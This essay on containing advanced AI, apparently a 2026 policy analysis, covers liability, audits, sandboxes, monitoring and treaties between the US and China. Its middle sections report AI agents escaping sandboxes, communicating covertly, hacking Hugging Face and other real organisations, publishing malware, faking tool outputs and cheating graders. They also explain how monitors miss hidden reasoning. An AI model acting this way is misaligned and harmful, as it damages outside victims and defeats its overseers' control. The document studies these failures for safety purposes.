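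The Hugging Face attack partly supports this argument, since a test of OpenAI's agents harmed an outside company. But the test still had some value because it exposed behaviour that OpenAI could then study, though a more capable agent might have concealed it.

The main practical difficulty with a ban on long-term planners is deciding how long counts as long-term. Developers now take a model that has learned to imitate human text and use reinforcement learning to train it on tasks that may take hours. If the ban covers agents that plan for an afternoon, it covers some of the industry's main products, and companies will fight it hard. If it covers only agents that plan over months or years, a developer could legally get quite close to building one by gradually lengthening the training tasks. A regulator could set a maximum task length for training, but nobody knows which length would be safe.

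### What an audit can check

Illinois is the first American state to require audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have technical expertise, must see unredacted documents and may not have a financial interest in the developer. The developer pays the auditor but can't make payment depend on the result, and it must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

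The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the act's requirements, including its own safety framework. The act lists ten subjects that a framework must address but lets the company decide how much risk to accept. A developer with lax standards could therefore pass its audit by following them. The developer also chooses the auditor and can replace it the next year, which creates a conflict of interest. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict, and they gave high ratings to many bad mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis.

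California adopted a voluntary version in September 2026. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must set up a system by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", but no developer has to hire one. If somebody later sues over harm, the fact that the developer had an audit is relevant but not conclusive, so lawyers may advise companies to get one. CIO Dive reported that a companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

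### When a ban weighs more than a fine

A fine of 3 percent of annual turnover equals about 11 days of sales, but it comes out of profit. A company that keeps a tenth of its revenue as profit would lose almost a third of the year's profit.

Suppose a company with yearly sales of $20 billion can release a model a month early by skipping a safety evaluation. The model would increase sales by a fifth, and half the extra revenue would go on running costs, so the extra month would earn about $167 million. The maximum European fine would be $600 million, so a company that was certain to be fined that much would do the evaluation. With a one-in-three chance of being fined, its expected loss would be $200 million, only slightly more than the gain. With a one-in-four chance, the expected loss would be $150 million, and skipping the evaluation would be profitable.

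A $1 million penalty hardly affects this calculation, because it equals about 26 minutes of the company's sales and less than 1 percent of the gain. The state laws may still influence companies in other ways. Journalists, investors and employees can hold a company to the promises in its published framework, and all three states protect employees who report certain dangers.

An order to stop selling a model keeps costing the company money until the company complies. If European sales of the model make up a fraction *s* of the company's total revenue, the revenue lost to a ban exceeds the maximum fine after 11/*s* days. If *s* is a quarter, that takes 44 days. If the ban also reduces running costs by half the lost revenue, the net loss exceeds the fine after 88 days. The maximum fine would therefore cost the company more than a short ban on a minor product, but far less than an indefinite ban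 on a main product.

Italy showed in 2023 that ordering a company to restrict its AI service can work. Its data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country almost at once. During the block, some Italians kept using it by making their connections appear to come from abroad. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and age checks.

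The Commission's equivalent power is limited. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, it can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a developer that refuses, up to the same 3 percent limit. Most large companies would comply. But withdrawal from Europe would leave the model running elsewhere, including inside the developer's own laboratory, and would cut off European customers who had done nothing wrong. A ban therefore gives a company a strong incentive to fix its model but would do little to contain one that is too dangerous to exist.

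### Strict liability and the limits of a company's money

Under ordinary negligence law, a victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. That is difficult when even the developer can't explain why the model acted as it did. Under strict liability the victim has to show only that the system caused the harm. The developer, who knows most about the risks, then has a reason to look for safety measures that no regulator has thought of, and to abandon a project if no measure makes it worth the risk.

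Aguirre would apply strict liability to systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence. "Safe harbours" would protect developers of weaker or more controllable systems from this liability, giving companies a reason to build those systems instead. A revised European directive, which member states had to adopt by 9 December 2026, goes part of the way by extending strict product liability to software, including AI, but victims still have to prove that the product was defective.

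The main objection is that no company can pay for a catastrophe. Suppose a company worth $200 billion is considering a project with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $200 million. It has a financial reason to spend up to $200 million on preventing the disaster, a fiftieth of what the risk would justify. If the disaster killed everybody, there would be no court to award damages.

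The nuclear industry has already faced this problem. Japanese law makes the operators of nuclear plants strictly liable without limit, but the Tokyo Electric Power Company could not pay for the Fukushima disaster of 2011. The government now estimates the cost at more than 20 trillion yen and had to take control of the company to keep it in business. The company had not built a high enough sea wall, even though its liability was unlimited.

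Compulsory insurance would help up to a point, because insurers would inspect developers and charge careless ones more. But insurers can also go bankrupt, and they have no record of AI catastrophes to base premiums on. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, so that a company pays for the risk it took while it still has the money. This would work best if AI disasters usually follow minor accidents of the same kind, and would not help with a system that behaved well until it could cause a catastrophe. Strict liability therefore seems useful for serious harms that a company can afford to compensate, such as a cyberattack on a hospital, but it is no substitute for a prohibition where the worst outcome is unlimited.

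### Do these laws protect the biggest companies?

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Critics of AI regulation make a similar argument. Compliance has fixed costs, which a large company can absorb more easily than a small one, and a licence can keep new competitors out. A $2 million audit would cost 0.4 percent of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million a year, but only 0.01 percent for one that takes in $20 billion.

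Supporters reply that the state laws place their heaviest duties on large developers and leave most start-ups alone. Some of the largest companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, also opposed SB 1047, which suggests they did not expect to benefit from it. The reply is convincing for the present disclosure laws but weaker for licensing, because officials would depend heavily on the leading companies' experts to decide what counts as safe.

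Exempting small companies also creates a gap. California's legislators admit in SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. Crowell & Moring cite a projection that more than 200 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2030, compared with a handful today, and some of their developers may have little revenue. A concentrated industry helps containment because officials can supervise five companies more easily than 200, but those five would also have more influence over the officials.

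### Would legal personality help?

Companies can own property, sign contracts and answer lawsuits because the law treats them as persons. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the law might one day also treat the most advanced robots as "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Victims could then sue the robot itself when nobody can trace the harm to a human decision.

Chesterman (2026) argues in *From Slaves to Synths?* that governments could make AI systems legal persons but should not do so now. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which owns nothing. Developers could disclaim responsibility for what their autonomous systems did. He would rather require people to monitor their systems more closely, ensure that investigators can trace the code, and make developers set money aside for possible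 harm.

A government could answer part of this objection by requiring every electronic person to carry insurance or hold a minimum amount of money. But an AI system that can own assets and sign contracts can also hire people and rent computers, and containment is supposed to limit such powers. If it had a person's right to a hearing, its lawyers could challenge an order to switch it off. Some writers favour legal rights for AI systems for a different reason, as a basis for peaceful trade with them. But legal personality would weaken the responsibility of the people who build and run these systems, and the law can restrain AI only through that responsibility.

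## Do technical barriers hold against capable systems?

Technical barriers act on the AI system itself, unlike laws. Developers usually combine several because each depends on assumptions that may be false.

### What each layer assumes

Isolation means running a model where it can't reach anything important. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains its frontier models in sandboxes, inside virtual machines (simulated computers that separate a program from the real hardware), on clusters with no internet connection. This works only if the model can't find a flaw in the barrier and the staff have set it up the way they think they have. Isolation is also rarely complete, since a model that is learning to write programs needs some way to install software.

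Developers can also limit a model's permissions to the files, tools and passwords its task requires. This works only if they know in advance what the task requires and the model cannot get anyone else's passwords.

Monitoring uses a second program to read what the model does and, often, its "chain of thought", the text in which it works through a problem before acting. It depends on harmful behaviour leaving a recognisable trace and on somebody responding in time. A series of steps can do harm even when each one looks harmless. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company began to monitor whole sequences of actions after trouble with a model built for long tasks.

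Shutdown works only if the operators notice the problem, every copy is running on a machine they control, and the model has not taken over the off switch. OpenAI's Control Room system can halt research workloads within 35 seconds of a stop command. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI built it into the infrastructure that runs the models, so it does not depend on each research project having its own off switch.

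These barriers are strongest in the laboratory. Customers want a model to work with their email and code, so OpenAI has to isolate it less after release and relies more on the model behaving well.

Computer scientists studied how to confine programs long before capable AI existed. In 1973 Butler Lampson described how a program could leak secrets through channels that nobody had designed for communication, for example by slowing the computer down in a pattern that another program could detect. Later writers worried more about the human guard. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI in two text conversations and both times persuaded the other person to let him out, though he never published the transcripts. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom concluded that an AI restricted to answering questions might be safer than an unrestricted one but could still be dangerous.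 Much of this literature imagined guards who were trying hard to keep the AI in, whereas the developers of 2026 were giving their agents tools and network connections to make them useful.

### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI intended its July tests to have no access to the open internet, and it had tested the sandbox. But *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that agents got out by combining several previously unknown flaws. The agents had been leaving one another messages since mid-May, during training. One team noticed this in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp its significance. They fixed the flaws they knew of and restarted the tests, and by 8 July agents were communicating and reaching the internet again.

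METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, examined the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

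According to Greenblatt, the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked. OpenAI had given them 898 hacking tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. Most agents already had the answers by cheating, but they believed the scorer would reject them for that reason. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found its answer, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

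Some agents refused to take part. One agent recognised that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, but did so when another agent told it to. OpenAI concluded that its agents were poor judges of whose instructions to trust.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access. The environments were misconfigured and did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied them.

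The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real company, and carried on. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation and published it. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model stopped when it realised that its target was real, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

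*Incident Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers 122 runs of seven models on a hacking exercise in late July. AISI deliberately left internet access open to learn what the models could do with the resources of a human attacker. It also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent invented several people to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, and the agents never tried to break out of its sandbox.

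OpenAI's barriers failed again on 20 September, after it had strengthened them. According to IT之家, a model in training used a gap in the network's configuration to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI halted work on its most capable models for 11 days. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that an agent had reached a public chatbot during a training task.

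### What so few cases can show

These incidents don't give a general failure rate. Anthropic's figure of six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, while Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs at AISI, or about one in five. Anthropic's figure covers many kinds of test, while AISI's covers a single difficult exercise in which some agents received faulty instructions implying that no permitted solution existed. AISI's runs were also not independent, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

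The cases also include only those that someone found and chose to publish. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April, but the company did not discover it until July, and neither of the two victims it had reached had noticed. A developer that has never reviewed its old test runs would have no incidents to report, even if its models had caused some.

Outside investigators had limited access even to the best-documented case. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at one week in July. By agreement, they did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage or the planned repairs, so most public information about these comes from OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since said a full inquiry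 should establish, among other things, whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause.

All these tests gave models a hacking task, often with the usual safeguards off, so they are weak evidence of how often a released model misbehaves in ordinary use. They are better evidence of what can happen inside a laboratory, where the strongest models run before anyone outside has seen them.

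### Stronger models or careless operators?

On one reading, ordinary security practice would have prevented the incidents. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and governance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI had programs that monitored its models' reasoning but was not running them on these tests. When it repeated the exercise with the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally runs with, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. Anthropic's models got into systems through weak passwords and other basic faults, and Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. At AISI, a careful volunteer was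 enough to stop the worst attempt.

OpenAI also says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. This may be optimistic, because the company improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. A test on behaviour they were adjusted to catch does not show that they would catch something new.

The other reading is that barriers fail as models become more capable. This best fits the July case, in which OpenAI had deliberately closed the connection but agents found flaws that no human tester had found. They got out again within days of the repairs. AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and was too slow to reconsider as models improved. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal account by one of the METR investigators, calls the attack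 a major warning shot and possibly the last.

Even a sandbox that is excellent for one agent becomes less reliable as the number of agents grows. If each agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of escaping, and the chances are independent, there is about a 70 percent chance that at least one of 1,200 agents escapes. If the agents can communicate, one that escapes can also let the others out.

The capability reading seems right about isolation, but the ordinary-security reading is right about most of what followed. OpenAI could not have repaired a flaw it didn't know about, but it could have switched on its monitors and acted on what its own staff saw in May. Ordinary security practice is also changing, since few companies used to plan for software that looks for holes in its own container. OpenAI now says that nobody should rely on sandboxing alone. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company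 concluded the July incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

Better-behaved models would put less strain on the barriers, and Anthropic is cautiously encouraged that its newest model was the one that stopped. But newer models don't always behave better. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it proved more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to exceed its instructions, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

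Intervening faster may help more than strengthening the barriers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes rules under which OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a monitor raising a concern. Staff then have 30 minutes to show that a serious alert is false, or they must pause the activity. The monitoring adds about 20 percent to the compute used by the work it covers. The two limits add up to an hour, which is much better than the eight days between the first attack on Hugging Face's servers and OpenAI's alarm, but Mythos 5's package reached 15 systems in about an hour.

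### A safety case before training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says these documents would ideally amount to safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The method comes from safety-critical industries (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already suggested that AI developers use it to explain why they think a system is safe enough to build or release.

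The main change is the timing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during development, but only for a model that reached the "Critical" level of dangerous capability. The new documents would come before further training of any frontier model, even one below that level.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes what the documents should cover. Developers would remove training tasks that reward cheating and track how often a model recognises that it is in a test. They would also use partly trained versions of the model to attack its own sandbox, and keep records that no agent can alter. METR and Redwood's findings support keeping such records, because more than 7 percent of the transcripts they examined contained tool outputs that agents had deliberately faked, though only in crude experiments. The run would pause automatically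 if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers would review each case, any of whom could veto the run.

A developer can argue that a model is safe by claiming that it is unable to cause a catastrophe, that the barriers would stop it, or that it would not try. Inability is the easiest claim to test, but it fails as models improve. Tests of good behaviour have a weakness because, as Cohen and his co-authors pointed out, a capable model may recognise them. Much of the argument therefore depends on the barriers, and proving that a sandbox is secure takes a great deal of evidence. If 3,000 independent escape attempts all fail, the developer can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the escape rate is below about one in a thousand. At that rate, 1,200 agents could still have a 70 percent chance of at least one escape.

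OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Its guidelines also leave out deployment, and the managers who can veto a project all work for the company running it, whereas an outside regulator assesses safety cases in British nuclear power. The blogger thezvi doubts that the proposal would be enough, but thinks fully implementing it would put the industry "miles ahead" of where it is.

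### When the reasoning becomes harder to read

Because isolation can fail, a safety case for a capable model relies heavily on monitoring, and the model's stated reasoning has been the most informative thing to monitor. It can reveal a plan before the model acts on it. It can also help explain an action afterwards. METR and Redwood worked out why agents had joined the July attack by reading the agents' reasoning.

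A model's written reasoning may not remain a good guide to its behavior. If the automatic grader that assigns rewards can see the reasoning and penalizes any mention of a plan to cheat, the model may learn to leave out the mention and cheat anyway. OpenAI therefore recommends hiding the reasoning from such graders. That removes one cause of the problem, but InfoCom reports that OpenAI also found monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

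A weaker monitor is dangerous partly because its results look reassuring. If the share of harmful actions it catches falls from 95 to 60 percent, eight times as many go undetected. Yet the monitor also raises fewer alerts, which a manager could easily mistake for better behaviour. A safety case that cites a low number of alerts therefore also needs evidence that the monitor could have detected harmful actions.

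OpenAI can fall back on monitoring the model's actions, and its newer system also examines the numerical activity inside the model as it produces each fragment of text. Actions are harder to hide than intentions, but the harm may have started by the time a monitor detects an action. Internal activity could give earlier warning if researchers can interpret it reliably in models more capable than those they have studied.

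OpenAI's leaders have since proposed a series of capability limits. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before a model passes each one. For the first limit, they want the evidence to focus on whether people can still monitor the model. They leave open who would enforce it.

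## Can companies and states bind each other to restraint?

A company that stops a dangerous training run bears the losses from the delay alone, while its competitors can carry on. A state that slows its own AI industry also risks falling behind its rivals. This is a collective action problem because all of them might be better off if everyone held back, but each has a reason not to hold back alone.

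### When holding back pays

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3. If only one races, it gains a lead worth 5 and the other gets nothing. If both race, each gets 2. If at least one races, the risk of catastrophe also reduces each developer's expected payoff by *L*.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets −*L*, B gets 5 − *L* |
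| **A races** | A gets 5 − *L*, B gets −*L* | A gets 2 − *L*, B gets 2 − *L* |

If B races, A does better by racing too. If B holds back, A gets 5 − *L* by racing and 3 by holding back. So when *L* is less than 2, A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and promises alone can't solve it, because each side would gain by breaking them.

When *L* is more than 2, A prefers to hold back as long as B does. In this coordination game, the main obstacle is doubt about the other side. A should hold back if it thinks the probability that B will do the same is greater than 2/*L*. If *L* is 3, A needs to be more than two-thirds confident that B will hold back, but if *L* is 8, anything over a quarter is enough. Better evidence of danger can therefore make up for some lack of trust. The table assumes that one racer is as dangerous as two. If a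 second racer raised the expected loss by more than 2, A should hold back even if B raced.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue in effect that *L* is large. They name three dangers for a state that races: a rival may overtake it, the race may start a war, and people may lose control of AI altogether. Earlier arms races carried the first two dangers, but the third threatens the winner as well. They don't think China is determined to race to superintelligence yet, and they worry that American policy could provoke it to start.

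But the players disagree about *L*. Rendall and his co-authors quote Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's head, on the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Someone who thinks the risk of catastrophe is small will see a Prisoner's Dilemma where Rendall sees a coordination game, and will regard an offer of mutual restraint as naive or a trick.

### What the companies did in 2026

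Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped this pledge in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the table's terms, Anthropic refused to be the player who holds back alone. That is understandable, but the policy now restrains the company least when the race is closest, which is probably when the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

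Both leading companies stopped some work after their models attacked outside organisations. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, after another escape, OpenAI stopped most work on its most capable models for 11 days and shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

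OpenAI restarted when it judged its safeguards good enough, and neither company made its pauses conditional on what the other did. The pauses show that a company will stop for days or weeks right after an embarrassing incident with its own systems, but they are weak evidence that it would stop for a year because of a danger that has not yet appeared.

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps to get beyond isolated pauses. The first was the plan for embedded evaluators, which Anthropic and OpenAI have both pledged to adopt. The other two were coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating internationally. Coordination within the industry is harder, partly because American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output, so the companies might need the government's permission to slow down together.

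On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. They agreed to supervise themselves better, through internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but did not agree to build less. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

Outsiders have checked very little of this. METR and Redwood's investigation did not cover whether OpenAI later stopped the training, as it said it had. The public has mostly had to rely on the companies' announcements about the pauses. Embedded evaluators could fill this gap because, with an employee's access, they could see whether a training run is still going. But they would have to be free to publish bad news without the company's consent and protected from being dismissed for it.

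### Where Washington and Beijing stood

The U.S. and Chinese governments have promised each other even less. In September 2026 they agreed to discuss the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two sides would meet by November.

The name "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is misleading, because Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) says the White House claimed that both leaders had agreed to use the term. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, and the Chinese one calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither text mentions a limit on building machines smarter than people.

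On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for more coordination to keep AI under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Bessent later said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than the 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But involving a human can mean anything from careful review to hasty approval, and nobody has explained how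 either side would check that the other was complying.

The United States tightened its chip controls three days before the meeting, and China objected. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

Even the incident channel needs rules that do not yet exist. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, points out that each government must require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two must then agree which ones to pass on. He thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. American state laws probably would not have required OpenAI to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face, so the US government might have had no report to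 pass on to China.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest September agreement may be close to the most that the United States and China can agree to. The United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Anthropic shows how hard it is for the leader to give up its advantage. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants international cooperation, but the company has also published a plan for keeping America ahead of China, in which it calls export controls "incredibly successful". These positions are compatible if a lead gives Washington something to bargain with, but not if Beijing concludes that any agreement would keep China permanently behind.

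### A treaty to stop superintelligence

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. The researchers want to stop AI from advancing, possibly for decades, until developers know how to advance it safely. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years if both countries paused. They therefore want the agreement to cover the whole world.

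The draft forbids training runs above 10^24 operations (the Strict Threshold). Runs between 10^22 (the Monitored Threshold) and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. The Strict Threshold is a hundredth of the level at which California's law starts to apply and a thousandth of Aguirre's proposed cap. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could legally train another one with as many operations as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24.

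Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at full speed, they would pass the Monitored Threshold in about a week but would need about two years to reach the Strict Threshold. If algorithms kept improving at Ho and Besiroglu's central estimate, then after three years the same 16 chips could do in a month what takes 10^24 operations today.

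The draft tries to prevent this by also banning research that advances towards superintelligence, including some work on algorithms, and research that would make the treaty harder to verify. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. The research ban is the weakest part of the plan, because a few people with ordinary computers can work on an algorithm without leaving much evidence. The Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons in 1972 and then ran an enormous secret programme, even though that work needed laboratories and fermenters.

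The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which could later admit other states. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections. The two powers would also keep using their own intelligence services, since neither would fully trust the body. Member states would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use and inspections, then move them into monitored facilities. At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant devices might show whether a chip was running an old model or training a new one.

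States that refused to join or broke the rules would face export controls, sanctions and visa bans. If these failed, the coalition would "disrupt" the offending project. Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would forgo useful technology, give up the American lead and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They also admit that governments currently lack the will to sign it. They think it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now. That seems plausible for the limits on chips but optimistic for the ban on research.

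### Plan A and tradable compute

Other researchers want a treaty that slows AI without stopping it. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a detailed scenario called "Plan A" in *AI 2040*. *AI 2040* presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

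In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo said governments should buy time, make AI research almost completely public, spread the technology widely, and keep the progress reversible in case their deal collapses. Each country would regulate its own companies while the other watched, so there would be no world regulator.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, describes how the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace existing ones through customer records. They move these chips into licensed data centres that both can audit. AI capabilities may then rise only to a ceiling that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems about as capable as the best human experts, and use those systems to work out how to make more capable ones safe.

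The scenario also limits growth to one doubling a year through cap-and-trade for compute. In a cap-and-trade scheme, a government fixes a total, issues permits that add up to it and lets companies buy and sell them. The United States has done this since 1995 for sulphur dioxide from power stations. A company that needed more compute could buy permits from one that needed less, without raising the total. The proceeds would pay for a dividend to citizens, which would matter a great deal because only 8 percent of Americans in the scenario still have jobs by 2036–37.

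Permit trading works well for sulphur dioxide because each tonne emitted does roughly the same harm. Computing operations vary much more, since one used to train a stronger model is far more dangerous than one used to answer a customer's question. Tradable permits can therefore control the overall pace and let companies decide who uses the compute, but they can't replace the ceiling on capabilities. Kokotajlo also suggests treating the two uses differently, for example by requiring companies to use 80 percent of their compute to serve customers and only 20 percent for research.

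If compute keeps growing under a deal that later fails, the renewed race would move much faster than the original one. At one doubling a year, the world would have 32 times as much compute after five years. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides would prefer fails because one of them can't credibly promise to keep it later. Plan A's solution is to build new American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If China broke the deal and tried to seize the American machines, the Americans would destroy them as they left, and China would do the same if the Americans tried to seize its machines. *Five Counterintuitive Insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, defends this arrangement under the name "mutually assured compute destruction".

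That co-author cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown would have about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years, or roughly 7 percent a year. Nuclear arms control offers little reassurance. Astral Codex Ten notes that Russia suspended the New START treaty in 2023 and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Plan A puts the chance that governments adopt it, or something like it, at only 5 to 20 percent.

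*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how governments would see each other's computing but gives no real procedure for deciding what to allow. This seems right, because two governments that can see everything may still disagree about whether a model is safe enough to justify raising the ceiling, and the side that is behind will usually have more reason to say yes.

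Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He expects slower American development to slow Chinese developers as well, since they build heavily on American progress. If he is right, the leader loses less by holding back alone than the payoff table implies. It would still lose something, because Chinese developers could do more of the work themselves once there was less to copy.

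### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could detect underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so checking compliance would sometimes require inspecting the site. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and the text of the treaty, and they never resolved these differences. The treaty they signed that summer banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

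Neither number came from a scientist. Suppose there were 50 suspicious tremors in a year and ten of them were secret tests. If inspectors chose tremors at random, three visits would give them about a 50 percent chance of finding at least one test, and seven would give them about an 81 percent chance. If only one tremor were a secret test, the chances would fall to 6 and 14 percent. Scientists could calculate these odds, but politicians had to decide how much doubt to accept. Kennedy also had to persuade two-thirds of the Senate, while Khrushchev suspected that inspectors would be spies.

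Satellites can find a large building that uses a lot of electricity, but they can't show whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or serving customers. Daley considers a modest agreement under which the two countries would declare large training runs in advance and let the other side monitor them. Data centres would keep records that nobody could alter secretly. A joint secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for access when something looked wrong.

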